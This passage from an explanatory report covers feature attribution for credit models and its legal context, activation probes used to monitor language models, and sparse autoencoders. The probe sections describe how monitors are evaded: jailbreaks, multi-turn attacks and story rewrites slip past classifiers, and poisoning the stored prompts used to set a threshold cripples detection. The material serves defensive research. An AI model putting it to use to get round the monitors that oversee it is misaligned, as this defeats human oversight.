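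Even without any written reasoning from the model, the shop can do half of the hint test by changing a suspected cause and rerunning the case, as in the earlier replay. This identifies causes in the input, which are the easiest for the shop to fix, but it can't show whether the model would have disclosed them.

The shop could also add a required "reason" field before the amount in its refund tool, so that the model has to write a short justification first. Text written before the amount can influence it, unlike an explanation the agent gives afterwards. The justification might still have no effect on the amount. Writing it might also change how often the agent issues a second refund, so the shop would have to compare refund rates with and without the field.

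## Feature attribution for predictive models

A model that scores loan applications or card payments takes input variables, such as income and number of missed payments, and returns a number with no written reasoning. These inputs are called features, and feature attribution measures how much each one contributed to a particular score.

### The Shapley value

Suppose the invented shop uses such a model to score refund requests for fraud. The model checks for two warning signs: several claims in one month (A) and a new delivery address (B).

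| Signs present | Fraud score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| A only | 30 |
| B only | 20 |
| Both | 60 |

A request with both signs, A and B, scores 50 points more than one with neither. A alone adds 20 points and B alone adds 10, so the other 20 appear only when the two occur together. The Shapley value, introduced in a 1953 paper on game theory, is an input's average contribution when the inputs are added one at a time in every possible order.

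| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 20 | 30 |
| B first | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

A therefore receives 30 and B 20, which sum to the change of 50. For a model with *d* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those inputs are present.

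### How SHAP approximates it

Most models need a value for every input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which usually fills in an absent input with values from a background set of real records and averages the resulting scores. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the record being explained and its average score on the background set. In a credit refusal from *The explanation dialogues* (2025), the average score for "good credit" was 0.7 and the applicant's was 0.32, so the attributions summed to −0.38.

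Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every combination of inputs, and 40 inputs have over a trillion combinations. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, scores a sample of combinations and estimates the values by weighted linear regression. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used 1,500 combinations and 40 background records for a model with 12 inputs, and each explanation took about 2.5 seconds. At that speed, 20,000 explanations run one after another would take about 14 hours. TreeSHAP is much faster because it uses the structure of decision trees, but it works only with tree-based models.

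### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME makes thousands of altered copies of a record, scores them with the model being explained, and fits a linear model to those scores, giving the closest copies the most weight. The linear model's slopes are the explanation. They describe how the score changes near the original record, so they need not add up to the record's score.

To see the difference, suppose warning signs A and B can have any strengths *a* and *b* from 0 to 1, and the fraud score is 10 + 20*a* + 10*b* + 20*ab*. This formula gives the same four scores as before. For a request with both signs at full strength, LIME would give slopes of about 40 for A and 30 for B.

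Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline record *r* to the actual record *x* and adds up how fast the score *f* changes with each input along the way:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ(*r* + *t*(*x* − *r*)) d*t*

For the fraud score, integrated gradients gives 30 and 20, the same as the Shapley values. If the last term were 20*a*²*b*, the four scores in the table and the Shapley values would stay the same, but integrated gradients would give 33 and 17, because it also depends on the scores between those four. The method needs a model with gradients, such as a neural network, so it doesn't work for decision trees, whose scores change in jumps.

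### The choice of baseline

The 30 and 20 come from a comparison with a request that has neither sign. If the shop instead compares the request with one that already has sign A, the baseline score is 30. B then receives all 30 points of the difference and A receives none.

In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) used a credit simulation to test how much the choice of comparison group affects the reasons given for declining an applicant. They compared each declined applicant with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed, chosen first at random and then for their similarity to the declined applicant. Choosing by similarity instead of at random changed the leading reason for 32% of declined applicants. Replacing the trained model with the simulation's true risk formula changed it for only about 7%.

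For some applicants, the leading reason switched from missed payments to card debt. The next table shows the one among them whose attributions changed most. The units are log odds of default, so a gap of 1.76 means the applicant's odds of default were nearly six times the comparison group's.

| Factor | Random near-passers | Similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
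| Card debt | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| All others | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Total gap (rounded) | 1.76 | 1.75 |

This applicant had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53% of the available card credit. The random group also used 53% on average, so card debt did not distinguish the applicant from that group. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments too, but they used only 27% of their credit.

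Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that a refusal notice should use a baseline close to the pass mark, because it has to explain why the applicant fell short. They examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing such notices. The procedure permits such a baseline, though the researchers' own example used a much more favourable profile. The advice to stay close to the pass mark narrows the choice of baseline but doesn't settle it, since both groups in the simulation were already close to that mark.

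### Correlated inputs

Suppose a model uses an applicant's monthly income and ignores a second column containing annual income. The interventional version of SHAP replaces each input independently, so monthly income receives all the credit. This requires scoring impossible records, such as a person who earns 2,000 a month and 90,000 a year. The conditional version fills in absent inputs only with values that fit the known ones. Because annual income determines monthly income, each column then receives half the credit.

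Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the interventional and conditional versions agree only when the inputs are independent. The interventional version seems safer for refusal notices, because the conditional version can attribute a refusal to an input that the model never used.

Sudjianto and Burakov avoid some impossible records by treating card limit, balance and utilisation (balance divided by limit) as one factor. Their six factors have only 64 combinations, so they can compute Shapley values exactly for each comparison record. However, a large value for this combined factor doesn't show whether a notice should name the balance, the limit or the utilisation.

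### How far the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six attribution methods. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means they rank the features in the same order. Agreement depends on the type of data, though, and the correlation between KernelSHAP and LIME was 0.90 on images divided into regions.

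*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs, but SHAP ranked LIME's top input eleventh. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) applied SHAP to several models of credit card default and found that the strongest and weakest inputs had stable ranks across models, but those in the middle did not. The later reasons in a refusal notice may therefore depend on which model the lender chose.

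Hwang, Bell and colleagues found that the way engineers encode an input also affects its SHAP values (*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, 2025). Patel tested this by replacing exact ages with the midpoints of age bands, without retraining the model. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but for 45% to 94% of people, the SHAP value for age changed by more than almost all of the variation between repeated runs. This is a smaller concern than these percentages suggest, because the model was receiving different ages and the ranking of the inputs barely changed. At the settings Patel used, LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between repeated runs as KernelSHAP's.

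Such disagreements are hard to settle by testing which explanation is more faithful, because the tests also give conflicting results. One test deletes the inputs that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's score falls. Another keeps only those inputs and checks whether the score stays about the same. If two inputs carry the same information, an explanation that marks only one of them can fail the first test and pass the second. A later section covers whether any of these explanations help people.

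### The impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if inputs that don't interact each get the attribution they would get in a model of their own. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

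The theorem concerns someone who sees only an attribution and wants to know how the score behaves near this record, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower it. For any test based on such an attribution, the worst-case sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. These are the test's rates of correct positive and negative answers, each measured on the model where the test does worst.

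If a model's only input is income, and its approval score is 10 at the baseline income of 20,000 and 30 at the applicant's income of 40,000, completeness gives income an attribution of 20, the difference between the two scores. The attribution is the same whether the score is still rising at 40,000 or peaked at 35,000 and is falling.

The theorem assumes a model flexible enough to take either shape, as most neural networks are. It doesn't apply to linear models, and the worst case it describes may be rare in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, where SHAP and integrated gradients still did little better than guessing. On simple tabular data, LIME and plain gradients could do better. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs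 instead.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the input and scoring the record again. A lender can easily do this with its own model.

### Explanations that hide a model's real basis

A company could also choose or design explanations to make an unfair model look fair, which is called fairwashing. SHAP and LIME both run the model on many artificial records, and a model can treat these differently from the records of real applicants. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites work in which models were biased on real data but both tools' explanations made them look unbiased.

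*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when an auditor can see a model's predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations produced afterwards instead of inspecting the model. AXE, a measure in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), always scored correct explanations above manipulated ones in a simulated attack, but the simulation covered only one kind of attack. Auditors should also compare the model's decisions for similar real applicants from different groups, which doesn't require trusting an explanation.

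### What would change the outcome

Even a correctly computed attribution can lead an applicant to change the wrong thing. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card utilisation together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each feature, so a notice listing the top two reasons names missed payments and enquiries. But lowering the utilisation alone would remove the full 4. If the utilisation figure were an error in the applicant's file, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

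In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) trained a logistic regression model on home-equity credit data and used SHAP and LIME to list the top four inputs for each rejected applicant. In 77.3% of SHAP's lists and 92.7% of LIME's, none of the four inputs, changed on its own, could have led to approval.

Much of this was due to the model rather than the attribution methods. No possible change would have led to approval for 22.2% of the rejected applicants, and another 36.8% would have had to change at least two inputs together. For the remaining 41.0%, changing one input was enough. SHAP's list included such an input for about 55% of this group, and LIME's for about 18%.

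A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with a card balance 3,000 lower, the model would have approved this application." Software finds such a change by searching for a similar record with a different outcome, while ruling out impossible changes such as a lower age. Cheon and colleagues use a related measure, the share of possible changes to one input that lead to approval. If an applicant with three loans could have two, one or none, and two of those options lead to approval, the number of loans scores 2/3.

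Counterfactuals can reveal strange behaviour that an attribution would not show. For one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100, Cheon and colleagues found that the only change in income that would lead to approval was a drop of at least 581. But many different changes may reverse the same decision, so a lender can report one that doesn't mention a sensitive input. A counterfactual also applies only to the model it was computed from, so an applicant who follows it may still be rejected if the lender has since changed the model.

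### Legal duties to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the rejection or tell them they have a right to request those reasons. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The interpretation doesn't prescribe a method, and lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Cheon and colleagues report that lenders typically run SHAP or LIME and list the top inputs in a letter.

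The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that these duties apply fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the duties remain. The bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in effect since 21 July, removed the test under which a policy's effects alone could establish discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule left the notice requirements in place. The National Fair Housing Alliance's lawsuit, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), challenges the rule.

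In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation of such a decision must enable the person to understand and challenge it. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* adds that the company can keep its algorithm secret but must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company claims that some of this is a trade secret, an authority or court weighs the competing interests. A list of SHAP values alone may not be enough, because it doesn't explain the procedure.

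Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that use high-risk systems. The proposed postponement of the Act's high-risk rules has since become law. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendment enters into force, and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* confirms that the rules for listed uses such as credit scoring start on 2 December 2027. Lenders should check whether the new date covers Article 86, because it is in a different chapter from the main duties for high-risk systems.

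Under either system, a lender should compute its reasons at the time of the decision and store them with the inputs, model version, comparison group and random seed. If it recalculated them a year later with a newer comparison group, it might get a different main reason for the same refusal.

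## Probes: classifiers trained on a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations to predict a property of a conversation, such as whether the user wants help with a cyberattack. Engineers can use probes to look for information that never appears in the text. Companies mostly use them to filter live traffic with little compute, but probes can also help to investigate a failure.

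### From labelled examples to a threshold

Of the invented shop's 100 double refunds a day, 20 don't follow a timeout. Suppose that in all 20, the prompt already contained the confirmation of the first refund. If the shop ran an open-weight model, its engineers could build a probe to find out whether the activations still reflected that refund when the agent acted:

1. They label 2,000 saved conversations by whether the prompt contains a completed refund on the order. Half do.
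2. They run the model on each conversation, up to the point where the agent is about to act.
3. They store the last token's activation at one layer. With 8,000 numbers per activation and two bytes per number, this takes 32 megabytes.
4. They fit a classifier to 1,500 of the activations and test it on the other 500.
5. They choose a threshold above which a score counts as "already refunded".

The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which computes a score

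*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the activation, *w* is an equally long list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The probability of "already refunded" is 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)), so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 4 means 98%. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. A probe with 8,000 weights can usually fit 1,500 examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so only its accuracy on the other 500 is informative.

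Engineers usually choose which layer to probe by trying several. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy rose with depth until about that layer, then slowly fell.

The threshold determines how many false alarms the probe raises. To flag 1% of ordinary conversations, engineers can score 1,000 of them and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. With that sample, the true rate could be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

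### Combining the scores of many tokens

The shop's probe reads only the last token. In McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, such probes consistently did poorly, because the evidence may appear anywhere in a conversation. A probe can instead score every token and combine the scores. Suppose one token in a 100-token prompt scores 4 and the other 99 score −1.

| Method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.95 |
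| Maximum | 4 |
| Highest mean of any ten adjacent tokens | −0.5 |

The mean dilutes the one suspicious token until the prompt looks harmless. An attention probe tries to avoid this by learning which tokens matter:

*s* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ (*v* · *x*ⱼ), where *a*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *x*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*q* · *x*ₖ)

The weights *v* score each token as before, while a second set, *q*, determines its share *a*ⱼ of the total. If *q* · *x* is 5 for the suspicious token and 0 for the others, that token gets 60% of the total and the combined score is 2.0. But the shares have to add up to 1, so in a prompt of 100,000 tokens the same token would get only 0.15%, and the score would fall to −0.99.

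Taking the maximum score across tokens avoids diluting a brief signal, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If each ordinary token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens triggers the probe 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens triggers it 59% of the time. Averaging over a short window is a compromise, because ten suspicious tokens in a row can raise the score much more than one stray token can, however long the prompt is.

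### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems when they trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 3,200 training examples, mostly short attacks and ordinary short prompts. They trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting points, then used a separate set of short prompts to choose the thresholds and pick the best of the 100 runs.

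The test data also included long prompts, which were not in the main probes' training data. The researchers made these by surrounding a request with code from public repositories, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. The last column combines the error rates on all nine test sets, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
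|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Probe with 20 maximums added together | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Attention within a sliding ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

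Training on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The sliding window did almost as well without training on long prompts, so the researchers chose it for further tests.

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. Flash has the lower error in the table, but the probe has the lower error, 0.9% versus 1.3%, under an alternative weighting that counts missed attacks a fifth as much. The difference on long attacks could be due to chance, since the percentages correspond to 7 and 14 misses out of 231.

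Other changes in the input remained a problem. This table shows the share of attacks that each classifier missed.

| Kind of attack | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safety training | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Pro as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Only 41 of the training examples were multi-turn attacks, so adding more might help with the first row. The last row is harder to fix because an attacker can keep adapting. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of such attacks, and that jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations are also not fully solved. Google still used the findings when it deployed probes on Gemini products.

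### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues built a probe to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. They trained it on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested it on six other datasets, most of them written by people. Its AUROC, a ranking measure on which random guessing scores 0.5, averaged more than 0.91.

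This was comparable to medium-sized language models trained or prompted for the same task. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. Neither rate is good enough for a filter that blocks users without further review. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes. In traffic where high-stakes conversations are rare, a larger share of the flags would be false, as with the shop's judge.

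GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o on what counts as high stakes. The researchers checked some labels by hand and found substantial agreement. Adding 32 labelled examples from the kind of data the probe would be used on clearly improved it, and with more such examples it outperformed the best prompted model.

Here, a simple mean did nearly as well as attention, unlike in the Gemini study. These conversations had at most about 4,000 tokens, and the stakes often depended on the whole conversation rather than one passage.

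### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

An operator can combine a probe with a language model in a cascade, where the probe scores every case and the language model examines only some of them. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

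In their main result, the probe sent about 8% of cases to Flash, and the two together made fewer weighted errors than either alone. An appendix gives about 3% for the same setting, but either figure means a large saving. The improvement in accuracy is less certain. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers chose the best setting by comparing results on the test data, which may slightly overstate the cascade's performance.

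A cascade of a probe and a language model can be more accurate than either alone if the two make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found evidence of this when they averaged the two scores, which improved the result even when the language model did worse than the probe. Giving a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B only the 40% of cases the probe was least certain about worked as well as giving it all of them.

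A probe adds almost no computation if the monitored model is already running. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 16 billion for a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a deployed system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The system adds about 1% to computation, while the company's earlier classifiers added 23.7%.

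### Rakuten's detector of personal data

The Japanese internet company Rakuten uses probes to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents, so it can remove them before further processing. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and developed the system with Rakuten, describes it in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025).

Each message goes both to the model that answers customers and to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The probe classifies every token using the smaller model's activations, which a sparse autoencoder, a network covered in the next section, first converts into features. Goodfire trained the probe on synthetic messages to avoid using customers' personal data, then tested it on real ones.

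The probe's F1 score was 96%. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of flagged items that are personal data and *R* is the recall. When Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find the data and scored its written answer, the F1 score was only 51%.

Training probably explains much of the difference between 51% and 96%, because the probe had learned from labelled examples while the prompted model had only instructions. A fairer comparison is with DeBERTa, a smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned on the task. It found as many items as the probe when the exact boundaries had to match, and more when covering half of an item was enough. The difference between the probe and the prompted model therefore doesn't show that the activations contain information the model can't express.

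Goodfire calculated that its method cost a tenth as much as using GPT-5 Mini as a judge and a five-hundredth as much as using Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. A fine-tuned DeBERTa should also be cheap to run, so Goodfire's better argument for probes is that an operator can add more of them to the same activations at little cost, without affecting those already in use.

### Spurious cues

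A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, which may not be what its developers intended. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes. When they removed the word "emergency", the probe no longer classified it as high-stakes. They had tried to prevent this by filtering out training examples that a simple word count could classify.

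In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 public datasets, several of which were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A probe could therefore do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. For example, if all the messages from one company's email archive are harmless, the probe can learn to treat anything formatted like an email as safe. An ordinary test can miss this problem because the test examples contain the same cues.

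Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations and got an AUROC of 0.996 when he tested it on examples from the same datasets used to train the probe. When he repeatedly trained it on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the AUROC fell by 8 to 16.5 points, and standard remedies such as reweighting the examples didn't eliminate the drop.

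To find the cues, Fomin trained probes on sparse autoencoder features and looked for features whose weight shrank or changed sign when he left out a dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features depended on particular datasets in this way.

The shop could make the same mistake. Suppose its engineers trained a probe on known double refunds, 80% of which followed a timeout, and on ordinary conversations, almost none of which had one. The probe might detect timeouts rather than double refunds. The engineers should include conversations with a timeout but no double refund in the training data, and test the probe separately on double refunds without a timeout.

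### Present but not necessarily used

Suppose the shop's probe for earlier refunds gives a positive result in 18 of the 20 double refunds without a timeout. The engineers already knew that the confirmation was in the prompt. The positive results show that the information also reached the activation of the last token, from which the model generates its next action. They don't show that the model used the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never access.

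*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the gap with a simple memory task. A prompt gave one key the value "apple" and another the value "banana", with filler text after each, then asked for the first value. When the small model Qwen2.5-3B picked a wrong value, a linear probe on its last layer still recovered the right one in 74% of cases, against about 2% by chance.

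The researchers fixed this by restating the correct value near the question. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the model got none of 400 questions right without the restatement and 399 right with it. The task is artificial, but the shop could try something similar by having its harness add "This order has already been refunded" to the end of the prompt.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarises two standard checks on what a probe's accuracy means. In the first, called a control task, researchers give each word a random label and train a probe on those labels. If that probe also does well, high accuracy may only show that the probe can memorise words. In the second, researchers remove the direction *w* that the probe reads from the model's activations, for example by replacing each activation *x* with *x* − [(*w* · *x*)/(*w* · *w*)] *w*, and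 let the model continue. If its behaviour changes, the model probably relied on something in that direction.

Even then, the model may use only part of the information the probe detects. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to give deceptive answers about whether statements were true or false, and broke the probe's direction down into sparse autoencoder features. They then removed different groups of these features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

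| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Important to both the probe and the model's answer | Up to 27% |
| Important only to the probe | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Both groups had the same number of features, so a feature's importance to the probe was a poor guide to its effect on the answer. The contrast was smaller in a stricter test, where the researchers used fewer features, chose them on half of the statements and measured their effect on the other half. The first two figures were then 12.2% and 8.5%. Researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out what a model uses, because they can't learn this from the probe's weights.

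### After a model update

A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model and can perform worse when the model is updated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models and tested them, unchanged, after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Across all the updates, probes for personal data had a drop this large most often, in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resembled them.

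The new model's activations usually still contained the information, but along a different direction. Duan could therefore often repair a probe without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map between the two sets of activations. This recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, or raised the probe's AUROC above 0.70, in all 111 cases that needed repair.

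AUROC can also hide a shift in the scores, because it depends only on their order. If an update adds 1 to every score, the order stays the same, but more ordinary conversations exceed the old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the model. The AUROC moved by less than 0.006 in every test, but in 11 of 18 tests the share of harmless prompts flagged changed by at least a factor of two. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 3,000 false alarms a day instead of 200 for a service with 20,000 harmless conversations a day.

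Mapping the new activations onto the old ones often left the false-alarm rate wrong. Running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing the threshold again from their scores corrected it. The stored prompts have to be kept secure, because if an attacker adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000, the tenth-highest score may belong to one of them. In Shire and Kim's tests, this raised the threshold so far that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

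The token a probe reads may also affect how well the probe works after the model is trained further. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested author-identification probes on a model before and after further training. The probes carried over well at tokens within the text, but only partly at the position where the model forms its answer. The shop's refund probe reads that position, so it may need retraining more often than one that reads the customer's message.

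Ordinary variation in serving, such as in batch size and numerical precision, matters less. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied both for 768 probes and found them stable overall. But the number of individual verdicts that changed was two to nine times what the difference in accuracy suggested, because verdicts that became wrong were offset by others that became right. An engineer who replays a flagged conversation with a score close to the threshold could therefore get a different verdict.

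### Getting the activations

An operator running an open-weights model can investigate past traffic by recomputing the activations from saved tokens. Monitoring live traffic is harder because standard serving software gives other programs the final token scores but not the activations. The mix of requests in a batch also changes at every step, so a monitoring program has to match each activation to a customer.

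*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library from Khatri's company, Wrynx, for running probes in the serving program vLLM. An inline probe runs before the next token and can stop the reply, but generation has to wait for it. An asynchronous probe runs alongside generation and doesn't delay the reply, but it may skip activations if it falls behind. In some models, vLLM splits a layer's output into two parts, and a program that saves only the first gives the probe the wrong vector without causing an error.

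The library's vLLM support is experimental and works with only one minor version of vLLM. In a laptop test without vLLM, eight inline probes on the small model GPT-2 increased the time per token by 1.28 milliseconds, or about 2.7%. The percentage could be higher on a GPU, where each token takes much less time, but Khatri had not measured it.

None of this helps a customer who reaches a model through an API, as the shop does. The shop could copy Rakuten and run a small open model on the same conversations, with probes that detect personal data or angry customers. But those probes would read the small model's activations, so they couldn't show what information the provider's model had available when it issued the second refund.

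## Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A probe finds only a property that someone has already thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and breaks activations down into a large set of learned parts, called features. Engineers then work out what each feature responds to. (For credit models, "feature" meant an input variable.) An attribution graph shows how features affected one another and the next token on a single prompt.

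### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately, using thousands of units called neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains that many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, so the same neuron might respond to both refunds and kettles.

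The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the concepts interfere with each other only slightly.

### Rebuilding an activation from features

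A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a strength *f*ᵢ for each feature *i*:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is a list of learned weights, *b*ᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions *d*ᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector *c*:

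*x*′ = *c* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Training minimises a loss with two terms, the squared error of the rebuilt activation and a penalty on the strengths:

loss = |*x* − *x*′|² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ |*d*ᵢ|

The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, which is what makes the autoencoder sparse.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (3.1, 5.5, 1.8), and *c* is zero. The encoder gives a strength of 5 to a "refund" feature, 2.5 to a "payment failed" feature and 0 to all others.

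| | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (3, 4, 0) |
| Payment failed | 2.5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.5, 2) |
| Rebuilt activation | | | (3, 5.5, 2) |

The error is (0.1, 0, −0.2), and its squared entries sum to 0.05. If *λ* is 0.5, a third feature that removed this error would reduce the squared error by 0.05 but add 0.11 to the penalty, so the training loss is lower without it.

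Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. The largest had 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals. About 65% of the largest SAE's features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% for the smallest, which had a million features. Some of these inactive features may respond to very rare concepts, but Templeton and colleagues class them as dead and expect better training to reduce their number.

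### Labelling features

An SAE's features come without names. To label one, a researcher or a language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and writes a description. Templeton and colleagues checked some descriptions by having Claude 3 Opus score how well activating texts matched them, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Their best-known feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to images of it, although they had trained the SAE only on text.

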